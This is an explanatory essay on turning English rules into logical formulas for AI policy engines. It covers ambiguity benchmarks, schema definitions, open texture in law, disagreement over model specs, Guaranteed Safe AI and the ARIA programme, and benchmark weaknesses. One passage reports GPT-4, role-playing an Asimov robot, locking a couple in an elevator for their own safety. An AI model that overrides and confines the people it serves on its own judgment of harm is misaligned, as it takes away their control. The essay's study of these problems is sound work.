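Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023), in *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, generated sentences with five types of ambiguity, such as "The man saw the boy with the telescope", and tested models on 200 sentences of each type. The prompt showed the model how to translate the simpler parts but gave no example of the ambiguous construction. For most models and most types, the five most likely outputs never included both readings. The best result was from a 16-billion-parameter code model, which included both readings for 15% of sentences mixing "and" with "or". GPT-3.5 scored zero on all five types, although it almost always produced one of the two readings for scope ambiguities and for attachment ambiguities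 like the telescope sentence.

People did not agree on the readings either. Three annotators judged 80 of the sentences and were unanimous on only 42. When the prompt contained examples of both readings, several models produced each one about as often as it appeared in the examples, especially for scope. These models could therefore write both formulas, but did not do so without such examples.

Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, made the test more realistic by having people write ambiguous questions about 846 small databases. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" could be a request for a list per gym or for the activities that all gyms share. This time, the researchers warned the models about ambiguity and asked them to write a query for every reading. Llama 3 70B did best, finding 31% of the correct queries for ambiguous questions, compared with about 65% for unambiguous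 ones. It found every reading for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions.

These models are long out of date, so their low scores are a poor guide to current models. The bias Saparina and Lapata found is more worrying for anyone translating rules. When Llama 3 got an attachment question right, it had attached the phrase to the whole list over 97% of the time, and for scope it chose the list-per-gym type of reading over 80% of the time. A company whose rules usually mean the reading the model chooses less often would repeatedly get the same wrong translation, and running the model several times would not reveal the error.

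By 2026 researchers were building systems to check the model's formulas. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses the English Resource Grammar and MRS to derive a sentence's readings, then uses an SMT solver to test whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If the search is incomplete or the grammar cannot handle the sentence, the system abstains. When it filtered formulas before they reached a solver, every answer that came through was correct. Models repaired 4.8% of faulty formulas without its feedback, 22.8% with it, and 62.6% when they could see the closest reading from the grammar.

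The system would catch the misplaced arrow from earlier, but it would accept either formula for the deletion rule because both are legitimate. It can show that a formula is *a* reading of the sentence, but somebody still has to decide whether it is the right one. Such ambiguity is common. Clark and Katz cite an audit of autoformalization datasets in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate formula.

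### Guessing, asking or enforcing the strictest reading

The simplest response is to take the most likely reading. This works for the deletion rule, since almost everyone means the any-manager version. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) tested this approach on security rules from AWS, where both work. A language model wrote many formulas for each rule, and a program grouped the equivalent ones and chose the largest group. Experts judged 20 cases and found the chosen formula unsafe in 25% of them, meaning it would allow something the rule forbids. When a model picked the most consistent answer instead, the formula was unsafe in 10%.

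Asking the rule's author is better if the question is good. An office manager who cannot read the two formulas can look at the log with Ana and Ben and say whether it is acceptable. A solver can find such a log automatically by searching for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. Acar and Goldweber generalize this to the "ambiguity residue", a formula that describes exactly the situations the candidate formulas leave undecided. If no such situation is possible, the author doesn't need to be asked.

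Asking which reading is meant has limits too. A program cannot be sure to ask whenever it should, because no AI can determine in general whether a statement is ambiguous, as *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues. Asking also works better for a standing company rule than for an agent's permissions, which may depend on a user's request and change mid-task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that users may approve permission prompts they do not understand.

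If nobody is available to answer, the engine can enforce the strictest reading. For the deletion rule, that is the single-manager reading, since any deletions that satisfy it also satisfy the any-manager reading. But once Ana has approved a deletion, Ben's approvals no longer count, and all deletions stop when Ana goes on holiday. Anyone who relies on the rule should instead assume the weakest reading. An auditor, for example, should assume only that some manager approved each deletion, because a single manager may not have known about all of them.

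Sometimes there is no strictest reading. The rule "If a backup differs from the original, the agent must delete it" could mean deleting the backup or deleting the original, and satisfying one reading does not satisfy the other. Enforcing both would destroy both copies, so the only sensible thing to do is ask which reading is intended.

Acar and Goldweber give a less drastic example, in which the word "authenticated" is ambiguous: "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." One candidate formula requires mutual TLS, in which both computers present certificates, plus a signed token authorizing payments. Another requires mutual TLS plus an internet address on an approved list. Neither formula implies the other, and both are stricter than the remaining candidates, which require mutual TLS alone or any valid credentials. Requiring both the token and an approved address would be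 stricter still, but on an open network it would block legitimate customers, because no list covers all their addresses.

Their method looks for the weakest formula that still guarantees the rule. A solver first orders the candidates by strength. The program then moves from a strong formula to the next weaker one and uses a language model to check whether the extra cases still comply. Moving from "TLS and token" to "TLS" would admit requests with a certificate but no token. If the service has to follow a card-industry standard that requires proof of authorization for payments, the model should reject this change, and the program stops at "TLS and token". The final rule may be stricter than necessary if the model wrongly rejects the extra cases, and it can let a violation through if the model wrongly accepts them.

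This method was safe in all 20 cases that experts judged, though so small a sample is still compatible with a failure rate above one in ten. Without the ordering, when the same model had to judge each formula as a whole, the result was unsafe in 25% of cases and the model rejected every candidate in another 30%. On 152 further statements, a language model flagged suspicious choices, and the researchers inspected those by hand and confirmed three unsafe formulas. There may be more among the choices the model did not flag.

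## Naming the things a rule speaks about

The formulas so far have used the predicates Deletes, CustomerRecord, Manager and Approved without defining them. A solver can work with undefined predicates, but a policy engine needs definitions because it has to determine from an actual request whether Deletes(d, r) is true. Somebody therefore has to write a *schema*, the fixed list of types, predicates and variables that formulas in a domain may use, and tie each predicate to something a computer can observe.

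### What counts as a deletion

A database log contains commands such as DELETE, UPDATE and REVOKE. The simplest way to tie the predicate to the log is this definition, in which ↔ means "if and only if":

∀d ∀r (Deletes(d, r) ↔ (Command(d, DELETE) ∧ Target(d, r)))

Under this definition, an agent needs nobody's approval to fill every field of a customer record with blanks, because that is an UPDATE. The company could define deletion by its effect instead, but then it has to choose the effect:

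| Action | The database ran a DELETE | Nobody can recover the contents | Staff can no longer read the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the record but keeping a backup | yes | no | yes |
| Overwriting it with blanks, with no backup | no | yes | yes |
| Revoking all staff access to it | no | no | yes |

A company that fears losing data permanently would define deletion as making the contents unrecoverable, so its agents could remove any record that has a backup without a manager's approval. If the company worries that staff won't be able to serve a customer, its definition should cover anything that stops them from reading the record, so revoking their access would also need a manager's approval.

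A broad definition of "delete" makes a rule that restricts deletions stricter, but it makes a rule that requires them easier to satisfy. Under the broadest definition, the approval rule covers more actions, so more of them need a manager's approval. But suppose the company also has the rule "The agent must delete a customer's record when the customer asks." With the same definition, the agent can satisfy this rule by revoking staff access and keeping all the data. The two rules may therefore need different predicates, even though both use the word "delete".

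"Approved" raises similar questions. A manager might click a button, say yes on the phone, or reply "fine, go ahead" to a message listing forty records. The engine can probably detect only the click, so it is practical to define approval as the click. Managers can accept this definition once they know about it, and it helps that the organization can change its habits to fit the schema.

### Worlds small enough to list

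Early programs that understood English hardly faced such choices. SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1972 program, dealt only with a table, a box, a robot arm, and some coloured blocks and pyramids. Its words corresponded to procedures that inspected or changed this world. In Winograd's sample dialogue, the user defines a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, then tells the program to build one, and it does. The definition worked because the program already had the terms "stack", "green", "cube" and "pyramid", and because its world contained no borderline cases, such as an object that was almost a pyramid.

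*Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes LUNAR, a program that let geologists type English questions about the chemical analysis of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. William Woods defined the meaning of each predicate as a procedure the computer could run to check whether it was true, an approach he called procedural semantics. To answer "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks?", the program had to translate "aluminum" into AL2O3 and "high-alkali rocks" into TYPEAS, the names used in the database. LUNAR had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 chemical analyses.

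In a 1971 demonstration, an early version of LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10% because of serious problems with parsing or interpretation. Nobody had told the users how to phrase their questions. However, the test included only questions about the contents of the database and left out comparatives, which the program could not yet handle. Woods says that LUNAR never had a full test in everyday use.

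The 78% is therefore a success rate for questions that the schema could already express. NASA had prepared the schema before it hired anyone to deal with the English. In the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Solving the Problem of Meaning*, Woods recalls NASA telling him that it had "formalized the data base", with consistent units and proper contents. Geologists also agreed on what olivine is, whereas most companies have no settled definition of approval.

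### Moving to a new domain

Woods wanted a method that did not depend on any particular database. He applied it first to airline schedules and then to the grammar his own parser used, a network of states connected by arcs. The method carried over, but he needed new links between words and data. The word "from" introduces a departure airport in "What flights go from Boston to Washington?" but the state where an arc begins in "Is there a jump arc from state S/ to S/NP?" Users might also ask about a "path" through the network, meaning a chain of connected arcs. The stored data contained no paths, so the system needed a definition of them.

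This work remained a burden for decades. In 1995, Ion Androutsopoulos, Graeme Ritchie and Peter Thanisch surveyed natural language interfaces to databases and listed tedious configuration among the disadvantages. They also pointed out that when a question failed, the user often couldn't tell whether the program lacked the grammar or the concept. Rephrasing helps only if the grammar is the problem.

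Large language models have removed most of the linguistic part of this work. A model can take the names of the tables and columns as input along with the question, and it can interpret "from Boston" without being given a definition. Saparina and Lapata, for example, tested the same models on hundreds of databases without writing a dictionary for any of them, although Llama 3 70B still missed about a third of the correct queries for unambiguous questions.

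Models can also propose a schema, and can list doubtful cases such as the blanked record faster than a committee would. But the column names don't show whether the company cares more about lost data or interrupted service. If the model guesses, its guess sets the company's policy, and may be hard to spot because the predicate will still be called Deletes.

### No vehicles in the park

The meaning of some words remains unsettled even after a careful person has written the schema. The standard example, from a 1958 essay by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart distinguished a word's core of settled meaning from a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature *open texture*, a term he took from the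 philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

Open texture differs from the ambiguities of the previous section, such as the two readings of the deletion rule, where someone can write down both formulas and ask which one the company meant. The park rule has only one formula, ∀x(Vehicle(x) → ¬Allowed(x)), and the difficulty is deciding what counts as a vehicle. Asking the author may not help either. Hart argued that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly undecided too. Somebody who banned vehicles to keep the park peaceful may never have considered whether letting children drive electric toy cars is worth some noise, so somebody has to decide that for the first time when the toy cars arrive.

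A rule can be hard to apply even when an object clearly fits its wording. In his 1958 reply to Hart, Lon Fuller imagined citizens who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that Hart's rule against vehicles in the park was meant to keep it out.

A schema can always stipulate a definition, such as that a vehicle is anything with wheels and a motor. The engine can then classify every object, but it bans motorized wheelchairs and admits a horse and carriage. Stipulation works well when mistakes do little harm and somebody can correct the definition afterwards. For example, a company that catches an agent blanking out records can restore them from a backup and add blanking to its definition of deletion.

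"Harm" is much harder to define. Poisoning somebody is clearly harm, but people disagree about whether it is harm to publish an honest review that ruins a restaurant, or to perform a risky operation that the patient wanted. Some of them disagree about what is bad for a person, others about what to compare the outcome with or who caused it. The effects of misjudging whether an action is harmful may also be impossible to undo.

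*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 plays an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. GPT-4 learned that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and then a couple who seemed unaware of this asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them longer risked doing more harm than good.

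### Disagreement over rules written for AI models

AI companies train their chatbots on documents full of such words. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and OpenAI calls its own a model spec. Two 2025 studies measured how much AI models agree on what these documents require.

He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into plain requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open-weight models judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%. Because a single dissenter counted as disagreement and the judges were fairly small models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, some of the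 disagreement may be error rather than open texture.

Courts handle open texture partly with conventions about how to read a statute. He et al. tried the same approach with 12 reading instructions based on legal practice, including one to read the rule narrowly and one to read it broadly in light of its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the model judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. Without one, they tended to read rules broadly, though not every rule.

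The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model judged each conversation 12 times, once under each instruction, and the researchers measured the spread of its verdicts as entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of readings that gave verdict y. For yes-or-no verdicts, D is 0 if all 12 readings agree and 1 if they split evenly. The rule "Your response must discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment" scored 0.265 on average over 5,000 conversations. A revised version, under which the response must not "promote or condone" these things, scored 0.027.

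This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A soup recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so a strict reader could fail it under the original rule but not under the revised one. However, the revised rule is also weaker, since a neutral answer about torture now complies. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended.

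Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for problems on a larger scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization", and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). In more than 70,000 cases, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

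That figure alone is weak evidence about any one document, because the companies train their models on different ones. The five OpenAI models in the group are better evidence because they share a spec. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole OpenAI spec and voted on whether each answer complied. The majority found fault with all five answers for 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and for 5.1% of requests where the five models strongly disagreed with each other. If five quite different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may not allow any answer. Zhang and colleagues found cases of this kind, in which the principle "assume best intentions" favoured helping the user and the safety restrictions favoured refusing. Defining the words in these rules more precisely would not necessarily remove the conflict.

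The judges' disagreements with each other are closer to Hart's problem. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1%, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. The judge model o3 found no violation because the curriculum contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet found a violation, on the grounds that leaving out two well-established theories makes the curriculum inaccurate. The spec requires factual accuracy, but it is unclear whether a curriculum counts as accurate if everything in it is true but it deliberately omits important facts. The researchers checked such disagreements and concluded that most came from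 different interpretations, not from oversights.

Both studies used models that are now old, and Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to cause conflict, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. A better model would misread the text less often, but it could not find an answer that the text does not contain, although several better models might all make the same guess.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

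If models disagree about what "harm" means in English, one response is to define it in mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches that would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, comparable to those for aircraft or nuclear plants. These approaches have three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

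In their notation, a policy π is the system's way of choosing actions. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. For the deletion rule, ψ could be the probability that, within a year, the agent deletes any customer record without a manager's approval, and the company could require that probability to be below one in a million.

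The world model makes this more ambitious than a policy engine, which checks whether an action fits a rule. A verifier with a world model could check what the action leads to, such as whether a deletion leaves a patient without a medical history. But the specification would need predicates for consequences, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that these are hard to write. They call "harm" a "vague predicate" with controversial edge cases. Replacing it with something easier to measure is risky, because a powerful system that optimizes for the substitute may find situations in which it no longer matches real harm.

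They nevertheless offer a definition as a starting point. It gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and it sets a default utility, meaning what is normal in the situation. An event X = x causes harm if two conditions hold:

1. The actual outcome o has a lower utility than the default.
2. There is an alternative x′ such that X = x, rather than x′, caused o rather than a better outcome o′.

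Suppose an agent deletes a record and the customer loses a warranty claim. The utility of this outcome is 0.4, but would have been 0.8 had the agent kept the record. With a default of 0.7, the deletion was harmful. Now suppose the company had warned its customers that it deletes old records, and somebody therefore sets the default at 0.3. The deletion was then harmless, although the customer is as badly off as before. The definition is precise about causation, but people who disagree about what counts as harm can still disagree about the utilities and the default. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that applying the definition in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

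### The objection and the replies

Critics doubt that anyone can meet this challenge. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young uses information theory to argue that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept like harm must be incomplete, and proposes enforcing safety limits physically instead. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, asked how anyone would specify that an AI system will not exploit human psychology.

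In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the proofs in one type of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. This is a serious problem for one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a system that refuses to synthesize any DNA that could be used to make a pathogen. The system's world model would have to describe how molecular structure relates to disease.

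Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. One of their replies is that the difficulty isn't specific to their approach, because most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do or be optimized for. This is partly right, though it doesn't show that anyone can solve the problem. A company that trains a chatbot on human ratings also relies on some notion of harm, but it doesn't have to write that notion down, and it doesn't claim a mathematical guarantee.

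A better reply is that a specification can be sufficient for safety without defining it. A town can ban all motors from the park without defining "vehicle" if it can tolerate the inconvenience. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. Young's argument does not obviously rule this out, since a specification that describes harm incompletely can still exclude every harmful action, though it would also exclude many harmless ones. How much useful work the system could still do is an open question, and the commenter asked for an estimate of it.

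They also suggest specifying the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not hit anything" is much easier to formalize. Some useful properties avoid the word "harm". An engineer might prove that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain listed pathogens. The list replaces an open question about biology with a comparison of sequences, although a dangerous sequence that is not on the list would get through.

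Finally, they expect AI to help write specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidates differ. That would help people notice that they disagree about the default utility in the warranty case, but they would still have to settle the disagreement.

### Where the programmes stand in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

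ARIA has changed that plan considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA therefore cancelled its funding competition for specialized machine learning and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser.

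In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". The programme will run until the end of 2027 and begins with software security, where it can build on an earlier success. In an American military research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

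ARIA justifies the move by citing the urgency of AI-assisted hacking and how quickly software can be tested. But much of the schema for cybersecurity already exists. Engineers have exact definitions of a memory address, a network packet and an encryption key, much as the geologists had for their minerals. Progress there would be valuable, but only weak evidence that anyone can specify harm.

Work continues on the other components. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), for example, proposes agents that learn a world model and build a symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. This could reduce the effort of modelling the world, but somebody would still have to say which outcomes are unacceptable.

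Ammann's thesis treats that as partly a political question. Ammann writes that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people must audit those. Ammann also calls for ways to let the people affected by a system deliberate over which risks are acceptable, and mentions specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the system did nothing. This sets the baseline that Dalrymple and colleagues left open, but it also means that a system that detects a fire and raises no alarm has done no harm.

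Governments have not settled the matter either. In November 2026 the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in the safeguards around AI, the first being the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks".

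## Learning the translation from examples, and what the benchmarks measured

Even with a finished schema, somebody has to link English phrases to its predicates, as Woods did by hand for LUNAR. In the 1990s, researchers began writing programs that learn these links from sentences with known translations.

Researchers also used the same collections of sentences as tests, holding back some of the pairs and counting how many the program got right. These collections are called benchmarks, and scores on them are still the main evidence of how well machines turn English into formulas. Several benchmarks measured less than they seemed to, and a company should understand how they fell short before it trusts a program to translate its rules.

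### Learning a grammar from questions and formulas

GeoQuery is a collection of 880 questions about the geography of the United States that goes back to work by John Zelle and Raymond Mooney in the 1990s. In the version that Zettlemoyer and Collins (2005) used for *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*, each question comes with a formula. "What states border Texas?" has this one:

λx.(state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas))

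The formula stands for the property of being a state that borders Texas. The program answers the question by listing everything in its database with that property. Some questions, such as "What states border the state that borders the most states?", need one formula inside another.

λx.(state(x) ∧ borders(x, argmax(λy.state(y), λy.count(λz.(state(z) ∧ borders(y, z))))))

Here argmax picks the state y with the highest count of bordering states z.

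Zelle and Mooney's program needed a ready-made dictionary that paired words with predicates. Zettlemoyer and Collins wanted their program to learn the dictionary too. They gave the program the names in the database and entries for a few general words, such as "what". The training examples did not mark which word in a sentence corresponds to which part of the formula.

Suppose one training pair is "Utah borders Idaho" and borders(utah, idaho). The program first proposes dictionary entries. It breaks the formula into pieces and turns each piece into possible word meanings, so the constant idaho could be the meaning of a name and the predicate borders could be the meaning of a verb. Then it pairs each meaning with every string of words in the sentence. The results include the correct entry for "borders", a verb with the meaning λx.λy.borders(y, x), along with absurd entries such as "borders"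 as a name for Idaho. On GeoQuery, the program proposed an average of 394 entries per training example.

Next, a grammar combines the entries into candidate parses. Zettlemoyer and Collins used combinatory categorial grammar, as Bos did for newspaper text. In "Utah borders Idaho", the verb first combines with "Idaho" on its right to give λy.borders(y, idaho), then with "Utah" on its left to give borders(utah, idaho). The absurd entries allow other parses, many of which produce different formulas.

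The program therefore needs a way to rank the parses. Each dictionary entry has a weight, and the score of a parse is the sum of the weights of the entries in it. The scores determine the probabilities:

P(parse | sentence) = exp(score of this parse) / Σ exp(score of each possible parse)

For example, "New York" can mean the city or the state. If the entry for the city has weight 1.2, the entry for the state has weight 0.5, and the two parses are otherwise alike, the city parse has a probability of e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.5), or about 67%.

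During training, the program finds the best parse that leads to the known formula for each example and keeps only the entries those parses use. It then raises an entry's weight if the entry is more common in parses with the right formula than in parses generally, and lowers it if the entry is less common. After several rounds, about five entries per example remained, including "run through" for a river that crosses a state and "the largest" for the item with the greatest area.

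Zettlemoyer and Collins trained the program on 600 questions and tested it on the other 280. It produced the correct formula for 79% of the test questions, and 96% of the formulas it produced were correct. Most of its failures were therefore questions for which it produced no formula. It could not parse "Through which states does the Mississippi run?", because no entry allowed "run" to connect with a "through" at the front of the sentence. This kind of failure is fairly harmless for a company rule, because the office manager sees that there is no translation and can rephrase the rule.

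### From answers to language models

From about 2010, researchers trained parsers on only questions and their answers, because writing formulas takes an expert but anyone with a map can say which states border Texas. The program generates many candidate formulas for a question, runs each on the database, and raises the weights that favor the ones returning the right answer. An office manager could teach a machine the deletion rule in the same way, by marking past deletions as acceptable or unacceptable without seeing a formula.

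In the mid-2010s, neural networks replaced the dictionary and the grammar. A *sequence-to-sequence* model treats the task like translation from English to French. One network reads the sentence word by word, and a second writes the output one symbol at a time. A mechanism called attention lets the second network focus on particular input words at each step, and another mechanism lets it copy names such as "Texas" directly into the query. By then the output was often SQL, the standard language for database queries. These models needed much less engineering for each new domain, but they almost always produced an answer, even for sentences they could not handle.

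Large language models have already learned a great deal of English and SQL, so a handful of examples in the prompt can replace thousands of training pairs. To keep the output well formed, developers can use *constrained decoding*. Before the model writes each symbol, a separate program works out which symbols could continue a valid formula, and the model must choose one of them. Torsten Scholak and colleagues did this for SQL in 2021 with a system called PICARD. For the deletion rule, the constraint could stop the model from using a predicate that is missing from the schema. If the schema allows only a person to approve something, the constraint could also block the reversed Approved(d, m), but it could not block the misplaced arrow, because the formula would still be well formed.

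### Right answers from wrong formulas

Training from answers has a weakness that also affects testing. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, illustrate it with an athlete's results in five races, of which the last two were relays:

| Year | Finish | Time | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2nd | 47.12 | Hungary |
| 2003 | 1st | 46.69 | Finland |
| 2005 | 11th | 46.62 | Germany |
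| 2007 | 1st | 182.05 | Thailand |
| 2008 | 7th | 180.32 | China |

The question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" and the answer is Thailand. A correct formula takes the rows with a first place, picks the last one and returns its venue. Another formula picks the first-place row with the longest time, whose venue is also Thailand. A third takes the year in the bottom row, subtracts one to get 2007 and returns that year's venue. Pasupat and Liang call the second and third formulas spurious because they reach the right answer for the wrong reason.

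Spurious formulas are very common. For an average question in a collection about Wikipedia tables, Pasupat and Liang's search found about 25,000 formulas that gave the right answer. Many of these are different ways of writing the same thing, but grouping those that behaved alike on 30 altered tables still left 1,237 groups per question. They had already warned in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (2015) that the problem grows as formulas become more deeply nested.

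Altered tables can also help eliminate spurious formulas. In one of them, the athlete wins in Germany in 2003 with a time of 180.32 and in China in 2005 with a time of 47.12. The correct formula returns China, while the longest-time formula returns Germany. Pasupat and Liang's program chose five informative tables per question, and crowd workers answered the question again for each. Where this method worked, it eliminated 92.1% of the spurious formulas. But in 11.3% of the questions the workers' answers eliminated every candidate, and in 9% they eliminated the correct group. Some workers made mistakes, and some altered tables made no sense, such as those in which people died before they were born.

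The deletion rule has spurious formulas too. Suppose the office manager marks three past deletions. The manager Ana approved d1, which is acceptable. The analyst Kim approved d2 and nobody approved d3, and both are unacceptable. The intended rule fits all three marks, but so do "Ana must approve every deletion" and "Somebody other than Kim must approve every deletion". A deletion that only Ben approved would rule out the formula about Ana. To rule out the one about Kim, the office manager would need to mark a deletion that only another analyst approved.

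Researchers face the same difficulty when they score a system that writes SQL. Two queries can look different and mean the same, so comparing them letter by letter is unfair. A common alternative is to run the system's query and the reference query on a database and compare the results. If the question asks for people aged 34 or over, the correct condition is AGE >= 34. The condition AGE > 34 is wrong, but it returns the same people from any database in which nobody is exactly 34.

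Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, built better tests for Spider, a widely used collection of questions about many different databases. For each reference query, they generated an average of 94 near misses, each by making one change, such as replacing a number, changing >= to >, or dropping a condition. Their program then filled databases with random data, plus values close to those in the query. It kept a database only if the reference query and a near miss that no earlier database had caught returned different results on it. The resulting *test suite* of about 42 databases per query caught over 99% of the near misses, while Spider's original databases missed 5%.

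Zhong and colleagues used the test suites to re-examine 21 systems. Checking results on the original database alone had given credit for wrong queries on 6.5% of the questions on average, and on 11% of the hardest ones. The older official method, which compared queries clause by clause, mostly made the opposite error, rejecting correct queries on about 2.6% of the questions. Zhong and colleagues also read 100 queries that the test suites accepted and the clause comparison rejected, and all 100 were correct.

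A test suite still cannot prove that two queries mean the same thing. One slightly altered query passed the tests even though it changed "younger than the average dog" to "no older than the average dog". The results differ only if some dog's age is exactly the average, and none of the random databases contained such a dog. Zhong and colleagues had not seen a system make mistakes that only extreme cases would reveal, but they advised checking again later, since researchers would start to optimize for the new score. *SpotIt* (2025) replaced the tests with a program that searches for a formal proof of equivalence or a counterexample. When ten systems were rescored this way on BIRD, a newer benchmark, their scores fell by different amounts, which changed their ranking.

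A formula that passes every test case may still be wrong, and for a safety rule the missing case may be the most important one. Benchmark questions come from people who want an answer, whereas an attacker looks for a request that the rule's author never tried, such as a deletion approved by an analyst whose job title contains the word "manager". Near misses are useful because each one describes a specific way to get the rule wrong. A tester can drop Manager(m) from the formula and check whether any existing test case then fails.

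### New structures from familiar parts

A high score can also come from test questions that resemble the training questions too closely. "What states border Texas?" and "Which states are next to Massachusetts?" have identical queries apart from the name of the state. If one is in the training data and the other in the test, the program only has to recognize a familiar query and fill in the name.

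Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, measured how much this had inflated scores. They replaced names with placeholders, grouped questions that shared a query, and put each group entirely in either the training data or the test data. A program trained on "What courses does Professor Smith teach?" and "What courses meet on Fridays?" might now have to handle "What courses that Professor Smith teaches meet on Fridays?"

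They also wrote a deliberately limited program that picks a query template from the training data and fills in its slots. By design, it can never produce a new query. They compared it with neural models on several collections, including GeoQuery, ATIS (questions from people booking flights) and Advising (questions about university courses). The neural model in this table uses attention and copying:

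| Collection | Template program, familiar queries | Template program, new queries | Neural model, familiar queries | Neural model, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | 57% | 0% | 71% | 20% |
| ATIS | 46% | 0% | 51% | 32% |
| Advising | 80% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

On Advising, the template program beat the neural model under the usual test, so that test could not show whether a system had learned how queries are built. When questions called for new queries, the neural model usually produced the query for a different, more familiar question. For 675 of the 705 Advising questions, its output matched some other query in the collection apart from the names.

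Researchers isolated the problem with three artificial datasets. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice", which translates to JUMP JUMP. When they split the commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When they trained networks on commands that translate to up to 22 actions and tested them on longer ones, the best result was 20.8%. The longer commands used only familiar words, as in "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice".

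Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, made this kind of test more systematic. Their dataset, CFQ, has about 239,000 questions, mostly about films, with queries for a large public database. A program generated every question from grammar rules, so the researchers knew which rules each one combined. They divided the questions so that each rule was about equally common in training and testing, while the *combinations* of rules differed as much as possible. They measured this difference as

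D = 1 − Σ p^0.1 q^0.9

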